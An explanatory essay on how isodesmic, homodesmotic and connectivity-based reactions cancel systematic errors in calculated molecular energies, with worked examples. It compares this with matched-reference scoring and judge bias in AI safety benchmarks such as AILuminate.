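# Isodesmic Reactions and Matched Comparisons of AI Systems: When Systematic Errors Cancel and When They Do Not

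## Systematic error in calculated energies and in AI evaluations

An isodesmic reaction is a chemical reaction, often hypothetical, in which the reactants and products have the same number of bonds of each type. Computational chemists use these reactions because methods that need less computation make similar errors for every bond of a given type, so most of the error cancels when the chemists subtract the energy of one side from that of the other. Researchers who test AI systems for safety also subtract imperfect numbers. They put the same questions to two systems, have the same judge score the answers, and calculate the gap between the scores. They may be tempted to trust that gap more than either score because they expect shared errors to cancel here too.

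### Random and systematic error

Someone who steps on a bathroom scale five times may get five slightly different readings. This scatter is random error. The readings fall on both sides of the true weight, and the average of many is usually closer to it than a single reading. If the scale also reads 2 kg too high, averaging does not remove the extra 2 kg, because it is in every reading. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component that in repeated measurements "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". The rest is random error. Systematic error matters here because it repeats in the same direction and does not shrink with more data.

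Anyone who knows the size of a systematic error can correct for it. If a scale reads 12 kg for a mass known to be 10 kg, its user can subtract 2 kg from later readings. A traveller without a known mass can still weigh a suitcase by stepping on the scale once alone and once holding the case, without knowing how large the scale's error is or even that it has one. If the true weights are 70 and 85 kg, the scale shows 72 and 87. Both readings are 2 kg too high, so the difference between them is still 15 kg, the correct weight of the suitcase.

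This works because the 2 kg error is the same in both readings, and subtraction removes only the error they share. A scale that read 3% too high would show 72.1 and 87.55 kg, putting the suitcase at 15.45 kg. That is off by 0.45 kg, which is much less than the error in either reading. But subtraction makes random error larger. If each reading scatters by about 0.3 kg, the difference scatters by about 0.42 kg, because it includes the independent scatter of both readings.

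### What a quantum-chemical calculation returns

The basic output of a quantum-chemical calculation on a molecule is the molecule's total energy. OpenMOPAC's *Heats of Formation versus Total Energies* defines this as the energy released when the molecule forms from its separate atomic nuclei and electrons. Total energies are very large by the standards of chemistry. For methane, *Applications of isodesmic-type reactions for computational thermochemistry*, by Chan, Collins and Raghavachari, lists a value of −39.72421 hartrees (the atomic unit of energy), or about −104,300 kilojoules per mole, from a method that takes little computation. The minus sign means the molecule has less energy than its separate nuclei and electrons.

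In principle, the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, gives a molecule's total energy exactly. But the computation needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of electrons, as Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, so chemists use approximations for nearly all molecules of interest. The classic approximation, the Hartree–Fock method, treats each electron as if it moved independently through the average field of all the others. Real electrons avoid one another from moment to moment, which lowers the total energy, and the method leaves out this reduction. *Additional background material on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1998* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 1998) puts the omitted energy, called the correlation energy, at less than 1% of the total.

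An error below 1% sounds excellent. But 1% of methane's total energy is about 1,000 kJ/mol, and the energies that decide what happens in a reaction are far smaller. The usual target, "chemical accuracy", is 1 kilocalorie per mole, or about 4.2 kJ/mol, which is roughly one part in 25,000 of methane's total. The figure is a convention, though there is a reason to want something that tight. Karton (2025), in *Three decades of quantum science*, points out that a change of about 1 kcal/mol in the energy barrier to a reaction alters its rate at room temperature by an order of magnitude. (The textbook exponential gives a factor a little over five, which is bad enough.)

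Hartree–Fock error is also almost purely systematic. Repeating a calculation gives the same wrong energy, so repetition doesn't reduce the error. The error has a fixed direction because a Hartree–Fock energy is never below the exact one.

Density functional theory, one of the better methods and the most widely used in the field, works from the density of the electrons rather than from their full joint behaviour, and the computation it needs grows only with about the cube of the system's size. But one of its ingredients, the exchange-correlation functional, has no known exact form, so users choose among hundreds of approximations. On a standard collection of 55 test sets, Luise and colleagues give the popular B3LYP functional a weighted average error of 6.4 kcal/mol, about 27 kJ/mol. Their own functional, Skala, which they trained by deep learning on about 400,000 accurate energy differences,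 has an error of 2.8 kcal/mol on the same collection. On a set of 200 energies for breaking small molecules into atoms, Skala's average error is 1.23 kcal/mol, close to chemical accuracy.

Composite methods, which add together the results of several high-level calculations, are among the most computationally demanding. According to Karton, these can stay within 1 kcal/mol with 95% confidence for molecules of up to about 12 atoms, not counting hydrogen. Less demanding composite methods can handle larger molecules, including many drugs, of up to about 50 such atoms, but without that level of confidence.

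Chan and colleagues describe two ways to get an accurate reaction energy. A chemist can compute the energy of every molecule accurately or arrange for the errors in those energies to cancel. For large molecules, often only the second is available. Even high-level reference calculations are generally more accurate for reaction energies, which are differences, than for total energies, so Luise and colleagues trained Skala to reproduce reaction energies.

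### Heats of formation and Hess's law

Thermochemists tabulate heats of formation rather than energies relative to bare nuclei and electrons, because nobody takes a molecule apart that far in a laboratory. The heat of formation of a compound is the change in enthalpy (the heat taken up or given off at constant pressure) when one mole of it forms from its elements, with everything in its standard state, usually at 25 °C. The heat of formation of an element in its standard state is set to zero. Methane's heat of formation is about −75 kJ/mol, so making a mole of it from graphite and hydrogen gas would release about 75 kJ.

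Carbon and hydrogen do not combine directly into methane, however, so chemists cannot measure that heat by running the reaction. They get it from Hess's law, which the chemist Germain Hess published in 1840. The law states that the total enthalpy change between a given start and a given end is the same by every route. It follows that the heat of any reaction equals the heats of formation of its products minus those of its reactants:

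ΔH(reaction) = Σ ν ΔH<sub>f</sub>(products) − Σ ν ΔH<sub>f</sub>(reactants)

Here ν is the stoichiometric coefficient, the number of copies of each molecule in the balanced equation. Methane does burn, and the heat of burning is easy to measure:

CH<sub>4</sub> + 2 O<sub>2</sub> → CO<sub>2</sub> + 2 H<sub>2</sub>O, ΔH = −890.3 kJ/mol

Carbon dioxide has a heat of formation of −393.5 kJ/mol, liquid water has −285.8, and oxygen, as an element, has zero. Methane's heat of combustion is −890.3 kJ/mol, so −890.3 = −393.5 + 2 × (−285.8) − ΔH<sub>f</sub>(CH<sub>4</sub>), which gives methane a heat of formation of −74.8 kJ/mol. Chemists can find one unknown heat of formation this way if they know those of all the other substances in the reaction.

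The heat of the reaction need not come from an experiment. It can come from a calculation, and then Hess's law turns computed energies into a heat of formation. LMU Munich's *Isodesmic Reactions* works this through for ethanol, using a reaction with methane that gives ethane and methanol:

CH<sub>3</sub>CH<sub>2</sub>OH + CH<sub>4</sub> → CH<sub>3</sub>CH<sub>3</sub> + CH<sub>3</sub>OH

Suppose ethanol's heat of formation is unknown and the other three come from tables. A Hartree–Fock calculation that takes very little compute gives a reaction energy of +10.9 kJ/mol. Combined with the three known heats, this gives about −220 kJ/mol for ethanol. The experimental value is −235.3 kJ/mol, so the error is about 15 kJ/mol, nearly four times the threshold for chemical accuracy. Each of the four total energies used in the calculation is wrong by thousands of kilojoules per mole, but nearly all of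 that error cancels in the reaction energy.

This is legitimate partly because the starting point from which energies are measured cancels in any balanced reaction, as OpenMOPAC explains, since the same atoms appear on both sides. Total energies are measured from separate nuclei and electrons, and heats of formation from the elements. The molecules' vibrational energy at absolute zero and the heat needed to warm them to 25 °C do not cancel, so careful researchers add both to the computed energies.

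But balancing the atoms is not enough to remove the method's errors. Breaking a molecule into single atoms is a balanced reaction, yet methods that use little computation do badly on it. Irikura warns in *Obtaining Molecular Thermochemistry From Calculations* that such reactions suit only high-level methods, whereas a well-chosen working reaction makes the results dramatically more reliable. The ethanol equation is well chosen because it balances the bonds as well as the atoms.

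### What an AI safety evaluation measures

An AI safety evaluation scores a system's behaviour. One example is AILuminate, a chatbot benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit association that develops tests for AI. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The evaluators start with a set of prompts written to draw out dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable answers in 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to bad medical advice. The system under test writes one response to each prompt, and a judge marks each response as violating or not violating a written standard.

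In AILuminate, the judge is a group of language models specially trained for the task, and people rate a small percentage of the responses to check its accuracy. Other evaluations use a single general-purpose model or only human raters. The score is the share of responses that the judge marks as violating.

A percentage of this kind is hard to interpret on its own, because whether 3% is good depends on how provocative the prompts are and how strict the judge is. MLCommons therefore grades most systems by comparison with a reference. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the reference is a composite of the benchmark's two best-performing open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with fewer than 15 billion parameters each. A system earns "Very Good" if it gives fewer than half as many violating responses as the reference, "Good" if it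 gives between half and one and a half times as many, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many.

A matched reference is a second system that answers the same prompts under the same conditions and is scored by the same judge. AILuminate divides the new system's rate of violating responses by the reference's. An evaluator can also subtract one rate from the other, which is closer to what chemists do with energies. If the reference gives violating responses 4% of the time and the new system 1.5%, the ratio is 0.375, which AILuminate grades "Very Good", and the new system's rate is 2.5 percentage points lower.

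The top grade, "Excellent", is instead an absolute standard. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it requires fewer than 0.1% violating responses, regardless of how the reference performs. Whether a system earns it therefore depends on the judge's absolute accuracy. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses, even a flawless system could not earn the grade.

Evaluation scores contain random error because the prompts are only a sample of what people might ask and because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Averaging over more prompts reduces this error, just as averaging repeated readings reduces the scatter of the bathroom scale. For a true rate of 4% and independent prompts, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points with 1,000 prompts and about 0.06 with 100,000. If the judge consistently leans one way, using 100,000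 prompts makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

Judges do have such leanings. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, lists preferences for answers in a certain position, longer answers, certain styles, and answers from the judge's own model family. The resulting errors can be large enough to matter. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with 6,442 human-verified labels in tests where attackers try to talk a model into harmful answers, and finds that standard judges significantly overestimate how often the attacks succeed.

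If the judges overestimated every attack's success by the same amount, a comparison between two attacks would still be sound. But the same paper warns that a reported increase in success may only mean that an attack is better at triggering false positives from the judge. The error would then differ between the two attacks, and subtracting one score from the other would not remove all of it.

It is an open question whether using the same prompts and judge helps cancel systematic error in a comparison of AI systems, as conserving bonds does in a comparison of calculated energies. No published work appears to have drawn this parallel, so it still needs to be tested. In a chemical equation, anyone can check the match by counting the bonds on each side. Two AI systems can share every prompt and the same judge, but the judge reads their responses, which differ.

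## How isodesmic reactions cancel errors

The chemists Warren Hehre, Robert Ditchfield, Leo Radom and John Pople introduced isodesmic reactions in 1970. The name comes from Greek words for "equal" and "bond". Their definition, quoted by LMU Munich, requires "retention of the number of bonds of a given formal type", though the bonds may have different neighbours after the reaction. A bond's formal type is the two elements it joins and whether it is single, double or triple, as shown in an ordinary structural formula.

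One of their original examples takes apart a small molecule called methylketene:

CH<sub>3</sub>–CH=C=O + 2 CH<sub>4</sub> → CH<sub>3</sub>–CH<sub>3</sub> + CH<sub>2</sub>=CH<sub>2</sub> + CH<sub>2</sub>=O

Methylketene's backbone has a carbon–carbon single bond, a carbon–carbon double bond and a carbon–oxygen double bond. Chemists call this a bond separation reaction because each of these bonds ends up in a separate product molecule: ethane, ethene and formaldehyde, respectively. Two of methylketene's carbon atoms are each part of two backbone bonds, so the products need two more carbon atoms than methylketene has. The two methane molecules supply these atoms and bring the number of C–H bonds on the left to twelve, the same as on the right.

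In 1970 computers could handle only molecules with a few non-hydrogen atoms, and only with crude methods. Pople's group used Hartree–Fock with a minimal basis set, the smallest set of mathematical functions that can describe a molecule's electrons. According to Chan and colleagues, the group still got the energies of some typical isodesmic reactions right to within a few kilocalories per mole. Chemists had already used error cancellation case by case, but *Approaching Coupled Cluster Accuracy with Density Functional Theory*, by Raghavachari, Maier and colleagues, credits the 1970 scheme as the first systematic approach to it.

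### An error for every bond

A simple model explains why this works. Suppose that a method's error on a molecule M is mostly a sum of contributions from its bonds:

E<sub>calc</sub>(M) = E<sub>true</sub>(M) + Σ<sub>b</sub> n<sub>b</sub>(M) ε<sub>b</sub> + r(M)

Here n<sub>b</sub>(M) is the number of bonds of type b in molecule M, ε<sub>b</sub> is the method's error for one bond of that type, and r(M) is the residual, the error left after subtracting the bond errors. Errors that belong to single atoms, such as those from the inner electrons, need no separate term because they cancel in any balanced chemical equation.

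Applying the model to every molecule in a reaction and subtracting the reactants from the products gives:

ΔE<sub>calc</sub> = ΔE<sub>true</sub> + Σ<sub>b</sub> ε<sub>b</sub> Δn<sub>b</sub> + Δr

Δn<sub>b</sub> is the change in the number of bonds of type b between the two sides. In an isodesmic reaction every Δn<sub>b</sub> is zero, so the middle term vanishes and only Δr remains. In the methylketene reaction, for example, the error for a C–H bond enters twelve times on each side. The ε<sub>b</sub> can be any size, and nobody has to know them, just as the traveller with the suitcase did not have to know how far off the bathroom scale was.

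This derivation assumes that the error per bond is the same in every molecule. For example, the double bond in methylketene must have the same error as the one in ethene. If it doesn't, the difference goes into r and remains after the subtraction. Chemists who rely on this assumption state it cautiously. Collins and Raghavachari (2024), in *Stepping-Stone CBH*, write that a method's deviations in bond energies are "similar for similar types of bonds". Elliott, Keçeli and colleagues, in *High Accuracy Heats of Formation for Alkane Oxidation*, expect "more or less consistent errors for each atom-atom interaction". A matched comparison of AI systems needs the same kind of assumption about the judge's error on each system.

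No law of physics guarantees the assumption. Quantum mechanics defines a molecule's total energy but not how to divide it among the molecule's parts. Jabłoński (2020), in *A Critical Overview of Current Theoretical Methods of Estimating the Energy*, similarly notes that the energy of a hydrogen bond within a single molecule has no strict definition, because breaking the bond also disturbs the rest of the structure. Assigning an error to each bond is also a modelling device, and the case for it depends on how well it predicts the errors chemists find.

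### 1,2-butadiene, worked in full

Chan and colleagues work through an example with 1,2-butadiene, CH<sub>3</sub>–CH=C=CH<sub>2</sub>, which is methylketene with a CH<sub>2</sub> group in place of the oxygen. Nobody has measured methylketene's heat of formation, but 1,2-butadiene has an experimental value of 162.2 kJ/mol, so they can check the calculation against it.

The method is deliberately crude. The energies come from Hartree–Fock with the same minimal basis set that Pople's group used. The molecules' shapes, their vibrational energies at absolute zero and the heat needed to warm them to 25 °C come from AM1, a method that relies on fitted parameters and needs even less computation.

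| Molecule | Hartree–Fock energy (hartrees) | Vibrational energy (kJ/mol) | Warming to 25 °C (kJ/mol) | Experimental heat of formation (kJ/mol) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen, H<sub>2</sub> | −1.11611 | 26.0 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| Methane, CH<sub>4</sub> | −39.72421 | 116.6 | 10.0 | −74.5 |
| Ethane, C<sub>2</sub>H<sub>6</sub> | −78.30042 | 195.0 | 11.9 | −84.0 |
| Ethene, C<sub>2</sub>H<sub>4</sub> | −77.07232 | 133.9 | 10.5 | 52.4 |
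| Propene, CH<sub>3</sub>CH=CH<sub>2</sub> | −115.65469 | 209.8 | 13.6 | 19.9 |
| Allene, CH<sub>2</sub>=C=CH<sub>2</sub> | −114.42037 | 147.4 | 12.4 | 189.9 |
| 1,2-Butadiene | −153.00141 | 223.1 | 15.9 | 162.2 |

The loosest match is an isogyric reaction, which conserves the number of electron pairs but not the types of bond:

C<sub>4</sub>H<sub>6</sub> + 5 H<sub>2</sub> → 4 CH<sub>4</sub>

The four methane molecules have a combined Hartree–Fock energy of −158.89684 hartrees, and the reactants have −158.58196. The difference is −0.31488 hartrees, or −826.7 kJ/mol (one hartree is 2,625.5 kJ/mol). The vibrational energies add 113.3 kJ/mol and the warming terms subtract 19.4, which gives a reaction enthalpy of −732.7 kJ/mol. (Small mismatches in the last digit, here and below, are due to rounding.) By Hess's law, −732.7 = 4 × (−74.5) − ΔH<sub>f</sub>(C<sub>4</sub>H<sub>6</sub>), so the calculated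 heat of formation is 434.6 kJ/mol, which is 272.4 kJ/mol too high.

The isodesmic reaction is another bond separation:

C<sub>4</sub>H<sub>6</sub> + 2 CH<sub>4</sub> → C<sub>2</sub>H<sub>6</sub> + 2 C<sub>2</sub>H<sub>4</sub>

Both sides have one C–C bond, two C=C bonds and fourteen C–H bonds. The Hartree–Fock energies of the two sides now differ by only 0.00477 hartrees, or 12.5 kJ/mol, and the vibrational and warming terms bring the reaction enthalpy to 16.1 kJ/mol. The heats of formation of the products add up to −84.0 + 2 × 52.4 = 20.8 kJ/mol, and those of the two methanes add up to −149.0 kJ/mol. The calculated heat of formation of 1,2-butadiene is therefore 20.8 + 149.0 − 16.1 = 153.7 kJ/mol.

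A homodesmotic reaction also keeps the immediate surroundings of the atoms the same:

C<sub>4</sub>H<sub>6</sub> + C<sub>2</sub>H<sub>4</sub> → CH<sub>3</sub>CH=CH<sub>2</sub> + CH<sub>2</sub>=C=CH<sub>2</sub>

Its calculated enthalpy is −3.8 kJ/mol, and Hess's law gives 19.9 + 189.9 − 52.4 + 3.8 = 161.2 kJ/mol.

| Reaction | What balances, besides the atoms | Calculated heat of formation (kJ/mol) | Error (kJ/mol) |
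|---|---|---|---|
| Isogyric | Electron pairs | 434.6 | +272.4 |
| Isodesmic | Bonds of each formal type | 153.7 | −8.5 |
| Homodesmotic | Bonds and the atoms' surroundings | 161.2 | −1.0 |

All three rows use the same calculated energy for 1,2-butadiene. Only the molecules around it change.

The numbers in the first table also provide a test of the per-bond model. The isogyric reaction converts one C–C bond and two C=C bonds into C–H bonds. If errors belong to bonds, its error should equal the error for converting one C–C bond in another molecule plus twice the error for converting one C=C bond. Ethane has one C–C bond, and ethene has one C=C bond. For C<sub>2</sub>H<sub>6</sub> + H<sub>2</sub> → 2 CH<sub>4</sub>, the crude method gives −72.1 kJ/mol and experiment gives −65.0, so the error is about −7. For C<sub>2</sub>H<sub>4</sub> + 2 H<sub>2</sub> → 2 CH<sub>4</sub>, the method gives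 −338.4 and experiment gives −201.4, so the error is −137. The ethane error plus twice the ethene error is −281 kJ/mol, while the actual error in the isogyric reaction enthalpy is −272.5. Errors measured on molecules with two carbon atoms therefore predict the error on a molecule with four to within about 3%, which is good support for the model.

The isodesmic reaction leaves an error of about 8.5 kJ/mol, which is the part that the model misses. Allene and propene show where this error comes from. Allene has two double bonds that share a carbon atom, and splitting it into two ethenes (with one methane to balance) gives an error of about +13 kJ/mol. Propene has a single bond next to a double bond, and splitting it into ethane and ethene gives an error of about −5.5 kJ/mol. 1,2-butadiene has both features, so the two errors partly offset each other, and adding the homodesmotic reaction's error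 of about 1 kJ/mol gives roughly 8.5. Some of the isodesmic result's accuracy therefore comes from luck rather than from how well the reaction is matched.

Chemists can also use the per-bond model to estimate the ε<sub>b</sub> and subtract them. They have done this since the 1980s with bond additivity corrections, which they fit to molecules with known heats of formation. Newer versions, described in *Bond additivity corrections for quantum chemistry methods*, also include terms for atoms and for the whole molecule. Buerger, Akroyd and colleagues (2016), in *A Big Data Framework to Validate Thermodynamic Data for Chemical Species*, point out that such corrections depend on parameters determined in advance for each method, whereas balanced reactions introduce no parameters.

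*Towards Accurate Quantum Mechanical Thermochemistry* (2024) compares isodesmic reactions with fitted corrections and finds that isodesmic reactions are often as accurate, and sometimes have advantages, but are less robust. Their accuracy depends on which reference molecules and reactions the chemist picks. Fitted corrections are still used. A follow-up, *Toward Accurate Quantum Mechanical Thermochemistry* (2025), derives them as part of a benchmark of 284 computational methods.

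### Matching the surroundings as well

In an isodesmic reaction, all C=C bonds count as the same kind. Chemists can distinguish bonds more finely by hybridization, a label for how a carbon atom arranges its bonds. A carbon with four single bonds is sp<sup>3</sup>, one with a double bond and two single bonds is sp<sup>2</sup>, and one with two double bonds, or a triple and a single, is sp. The middle carbon of allene is sp and both carbons of ethene are sp<sup>2</sup>, so allene's double bonds differ from ethene's even though they look the same in a structural formula.

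LMU Munich recommends a definition of homodesmotic reactions that Steven Wheeler and three colleagues published in 2009. It requires both sides to have equal numbers of each type of carbon–carbon bond, sorted by the hybridization of the two carbons, and equal numbers of each type of carbon atom, sorted by hybridization and number of attached hydrogens. The isodesmic reaction for 1,2-butadiene does not meet this definition, because 1,2-butadiene has an sp carbon and neither ethane nor ethene does. In the homodesmotic reaction, the central carbon of allene matches that sp carbon.

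Chemists did not design homodesmotic reactions only to cancel computational errors. *Homodesmotic reactions for the assessment of stabilization energies* (1976) uses them to find out how much extra stability benzene and related ring molecules have because of their ring structure. In this application the match removes real energy differences. Changing a carbon's hybridization has an energy cost of its own, and a reaction that conserves hybridization keeps most of that cost out of the answer. The definition in IUPAC's *homodesmotic reaction* (2014), an entry in the glossary of the international chemistry union, includes the classic example:

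C<sub>6</sub>H<sub>6</sub> + 3 CH<sub>2</sub>=CH<sub>2</sub> → 3 CH<sub>2</sub>=CH–CH=CH<sub>2</sub>

The calculated enthalpy is about 100 kJ/mol. Bonds, hybridization and attached hydrogens all match on both sides of the equation, so chemists interpret that energy as the stability benzene gains from its ring of shared electrons. A large reaction energy in a well-matched equation can therefore reflect a real chemical effect rather than an error.

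Other groups added schemes with names such as semihomodesmotic, isogeitonic and isoplesiotic. In the review *Homodesmotic reactions for thermochemistry*, Wheeler (2011) complains of non-equivalent definitions and a great deal of confusion. Chan and colleagues note that researchers sometimes call a reaction homodesmotic when it is only isodesmic.

The 2009 paper by Wheeler's group tried to resolve this by arranging the reaction types for hydrocarbons in a sequence, each conserving more structure than the one before. Hyperhomodesmotic reactions, at the top of the sequence, also preserve the first layer of groups around each bond. They gave heats of formation within about 1 kJ/mol for a range of hydrocarbons, using quite modest methods. However, *Accurate Thermochemistry of Hydrocarbon Radicals*, which extends the sequence to molecules with unpaired electrons, reports that the existing definition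 of hyperhomodesmotic reactions was flawed.

### The connectivity-based hierarchy

Sorting carbon atoms by hand is tedious, and the schemes for hydrocarbons do not carry over easily to molecules with oxygen, nitrogen or sulphur. The chemist must also choose between reactions that give different answers. Buerger and colleagues found 143 distinct isodesmic reactions for butanoic acid, which has only six non-hydrogen atoms.

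In 2011, Krishnan Raghavachari's group at Indiana University introduced the connectivity-based hierarchy (CBH), which generates the reactions using only a list of which atoms are bonded to which. Each level, or rung, cuts the molecule into overlapping fragments and caps the cut bonds with hydrogen. Higher rungs use larger fragments. For 1,2-butadiene, the first three rungs are the three reactions worked through above.

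CBH-0 treats each non-hydrogen atom separately. Capping the four carbons of 1,2-butadiene with hydrogen gives four methane molecules, and five hydrogen molecules balance the equation for this isogyric reaction.

CBH-1 turns each bond between non-hydrogen atoms into a separate molecule, so the three backbone bonds become two ethenes and an ethane. The two inner carbons each belong to two bonds, so the products contain them twice. Adding one methane for each to the left side corrects for this and gives the isodesmic reaction.

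CBH-2 makes a fragment from each non-hydrogen atom and its immediate neighbours. In order along the chain, these fragments are ethene, allene, propene and ethane, which go on the right. Neighbouring fragments overlap in the three backbone bonds, so two ethenes and an ethane go on the left. One ethene and the ethane appear on both sides and cancel, leaving the homodesmotic reaction.

CBH-3 takes each bond together with the atoms attached to its two ends. 1,2-butadiene is too small for CBH-3 because the fragment around its middle bond would be the whole molecule. Collins and Raghavachari therefore test CBH-3 only on molecules with a chain of at least five non-hydrogen atoms.

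The balancing molecules on each rung come from the fragments of the rung below, so a computer can write the equations. A free program called pyCBH does this from a line of text that encodes the molecule's structure. Each molecule has only one CBH reaction per rung, so nobody has to choose among 143. That reaction may not always be the best one available.

Raghavachari and colleagues describe the first test of the hierarchy, on 20 neutral organic molecules with 6 to 13 non-hydrogen atoms. The group combined seven approximate density functionals with experimental heats of formation for the fragments, and compared the results with experiment. The table gives the mean absolute deviations that Chan and colleagues list for four of the functionals, and the average for all seven.

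| Functional | CBH-1 (kJ/mol) | CBH-2 (kJ/mol) | CBH-3 (kJ/mol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3LYP | 31.7 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| TPSSh | 32.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| B-PW91 | 30.2 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| M06-2X | 11.4 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Average of all seven | 21.9 | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Most of the improvement comes in going from CBH-1 to CBH-2, where the fragments start to include each atom's neighbours. The step to CBH-3 helps less, and not at all for B-PW91. The functionals' mean deviations also become much more similar, ranging from 8.7 to 32.8 kJ/mol on CBH-1 but only from 4.8 to 7.2 kJ/mol on CBH-2.

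The errors in the isodesmic column are larger than in the 1,2-butadiene example, where a much cruder method was off by only 8.5 kJ/mol, because these molecules are larger. Each place where a bond's surroundings differ from those in the reference molecule can add to the residual error, so the error can build up as the number of bonds grows. Conserving bonds was a big step forward for the small molecules of 1970, but on its own it falls well short of chemical accuracy for these larger ones.

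The same approach works for properties other than heats of formation. Breaking a bond usually turns one molecule with paired electrons into two radicals, which have unpaired electrons. Approximate methods often describe radicals poorly. For 261 bond energies, Chan and colleagues report that B3LYP has a mean deviation of 26.7 kJ/mol from a high-level method. Calculating each bond energy relative to that of a C–H bond in methane puts the same number of radicals on both sides, but the deviation falls only to 20.1 kJ/mol. It falls to 7.4 kJ/mol when bonds between two non-hydrogen atoms are instead compared with the C–C bond in ethane, which resembles them more closely.

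### Correcting a large molecule with small fragments

Higher rungs need reliable heats of formation for larger fragments, which can have up to eight non-hydrogen atoms on CBH-3. Experimental values tend to become less certain as molecules grow, and many fragments have none. In 2013, Raghavachari's group replaced the experimental values with calculated ones, using a fast method for the whole molecule and a more computationally demanding method for only the fragments.

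The derivation takes one step. If the fragments match the molecule well, the cheap and expensive methods should give nearly the same energy for the CBH reaction. Setting the two reaction energies equal and solving for the energy of the whole molecule gives:

E<sub>high</sub>(M) ≈ E<sub>low</sub>(M) + Σ<sub>i</sub> c<sub>i</sub> [E<sub>high</sub>(i) − E<sub>low</sub>(i)]

The sum runs over the fragments i. The coefficient c<sub>i</sub> is positive for the fragments on the product side and negative for the overlaps on the reactant side. For 1,2-butadiene on CBH-2, the correction is the gap between the high-level and low-level methods for propene, plus the gap for allene, minus the gap for ethene. If the high-level method is close to the truth, each gap is the low-level method's error on one fragment, with the sign reversed, so adding the correction removes these local errors from the total.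 Like the original isodesmic scheme, the formula assumes that a group of atoms carries the same error in the fragment as in the whole molecule, but it applies this assumption to larger pieces.

This can save a great deal of computation. The usual high-accuracy method is a form of coupled cluster theory, which calculates how electrons avoid one another. The computation it needs grows with the seventh power of the molecule's size, so doubling the size takes about 128 times as much. But on a given rung, the fragments stay small however large the molecule is. A longer molecule has more of them, so the high-accuracy computation grows only in proportion to the molecule's length. Many molecules also share the same fragments, and pyCBH keeps a table of their energies, so some corrections need no new fragment calculations.

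In an early test on 30 organic molecules, the corrected energies differed from direct coupled cluster calculations by an average of 1.3 kJ/mol with CBH-2 and 0.8 kJ/mol with CBH-3. The lower-level method in that test was fairly sophisticated, though. The test also measured only how well the fragment corrections reproduce coupled cluster energies, so the accuracy of the corrected energies still depends on the accuracy of coupled cluster.

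For a reaction between large molecules, the correction is often smaller still. A chemist can write the CBH equation for each reactant and product, then subtract the reactants' equations from the products'. Fragments from unchanged parts of the molecules cancel. When a sugar's ring opens, for instance, only the fragments around the group that changes need a compute-intensive calculation.

The group tested this on 25 organic reactions, using the composite method G4 as the standard. B3LYP alone had a mean deviation of 54.0 kJ/mol. An isodesmic correction reduced this to 40.2, and CBH-2 reduced it to 7.1. Across the dozen density functional methods that Chan and colleagues list for these reactions, the uncorrected deviations range from 9.2 to 54.0 kJ/mol and the CBH-2 deviations from 4.2 to 9.2. For Hartree–Fock, CBH-2 reduced the deviation from 55.7 to 8.8. Raghavachari and colleagues conclude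 that the disagreements between functionals come mostly from systematic errors that build up in small local fragments. The data support this well, because corrections taken from fragments of a few atoms could not have removed so much of the disagreement if the errors came mainly from interactions across the whole molecule.

More recent work combines several methods. Collins and Raghavachari use a fast method for the whole molecule, a slower one to correct the result with larger fragments, and the slowest to correct that with smaller fragments. On 959 medium-sized organic molecules, their best version has an average error of 3.2 kJ/mol against energies of coupled cluster quality, which is within chemical accuracy. For the molecules without rings, the average error is 1.8 kJ/mol. Elliott and colleagues automated a related procedure for 194 molecules important in combustion, many of them radicals,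 and estimate uncertainties of 0.8 to 2.1 kJ/mol at two standard deviations.

However, a fragment can correct only the errors that occur within it. Interactions between distant parts of a molecule do not appear in any of its fragments, so the lower-level method's errors in describing them remain. Chan and colleagues therefore advise choosing that method carefully, even though the correction makes most lower-level methods look alike.

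## Why conserving bonds is sometimes not enough

### Attractions that no bond count includes

Alkanes, the main components of petrol and natural gas, have only C–C and C–H single bonds, so they ought to be the easiest molecules for an isodesmic reaction. Bond separation turns each C–C bond of an alkane with m carbon atoms into a molecule of ethane:

C<sub>m</sub>H<sub>2m+2</sub> + (m − 2) CH<sub>4</sub> → (m − 1) C<sub>2</sub>H<sub>6</sub>

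Both sides have m − 1 C–C bonds and 6(m − 1) C–H bonds. Even so, common density functionals get the energy of this reaction wrong, and their error grows with the length of the chain.

The bond count misses a weak attraction between carbon groups that share a neighbour but no bond. Chemists call it a 1,3-interaction because it acts between the first and third carbons in a row. A straight chain of m carbons has m − 2 such pairs, so octane has six. Methane and ethane have none, so the reaction removes them all. Karton, Gruzman and Martin (2009) calculated the energy of the octane reaction with a high-level composite method in *Benchmark thermochemistry of the CnH2n+2 alkane isomers (n=2-8)*. The main components of that energy add up to about 55 kJ/mol. Hartree–Fock accounts for only 20 of that, and the other 35 comes from electrons avoiding one another, an effect that less demanding methods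 can only approximate.

*Range-separated meta-GGA functional designed for noncovalent interactions* (Modrzejewski, Chałasiński and Szczęśniak, 2014) cites a study in which Johnson, Contreras-García and Yang traced the functionals' error to the space between these next-but-one groups. When the chain breaks up, the electron density there changes in a way typical of weak attractions between groups that are not bonded to each other.

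Karton and colleagues tested 25 functionals on straight and branched alkanes with up to eight carbons. The table gives root-mean-square errors (an average that gives large errors extra weight) for four of the functionals, converted to kJ/mol. The last column includes a correction for dispersion, the attraction that arises when electrons in nearby groups move in step. The correction estimates this attraction for every pair of atoms and adds it to the energy.

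| Functional | Breaking into atoms | Splitting into ethane, straight chains | Splitting into ethane, all alkanes | Splitting into ethane, all alkanes, with dispersion correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3LYP | 69.5 | 18.9 | 27.6 | 1.5 |
| PBE | 57.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 1.7 |
| PBE0 | 7.1 | 14.2 | 20.4 | 2.8 |
| M06-2X | 31.0 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

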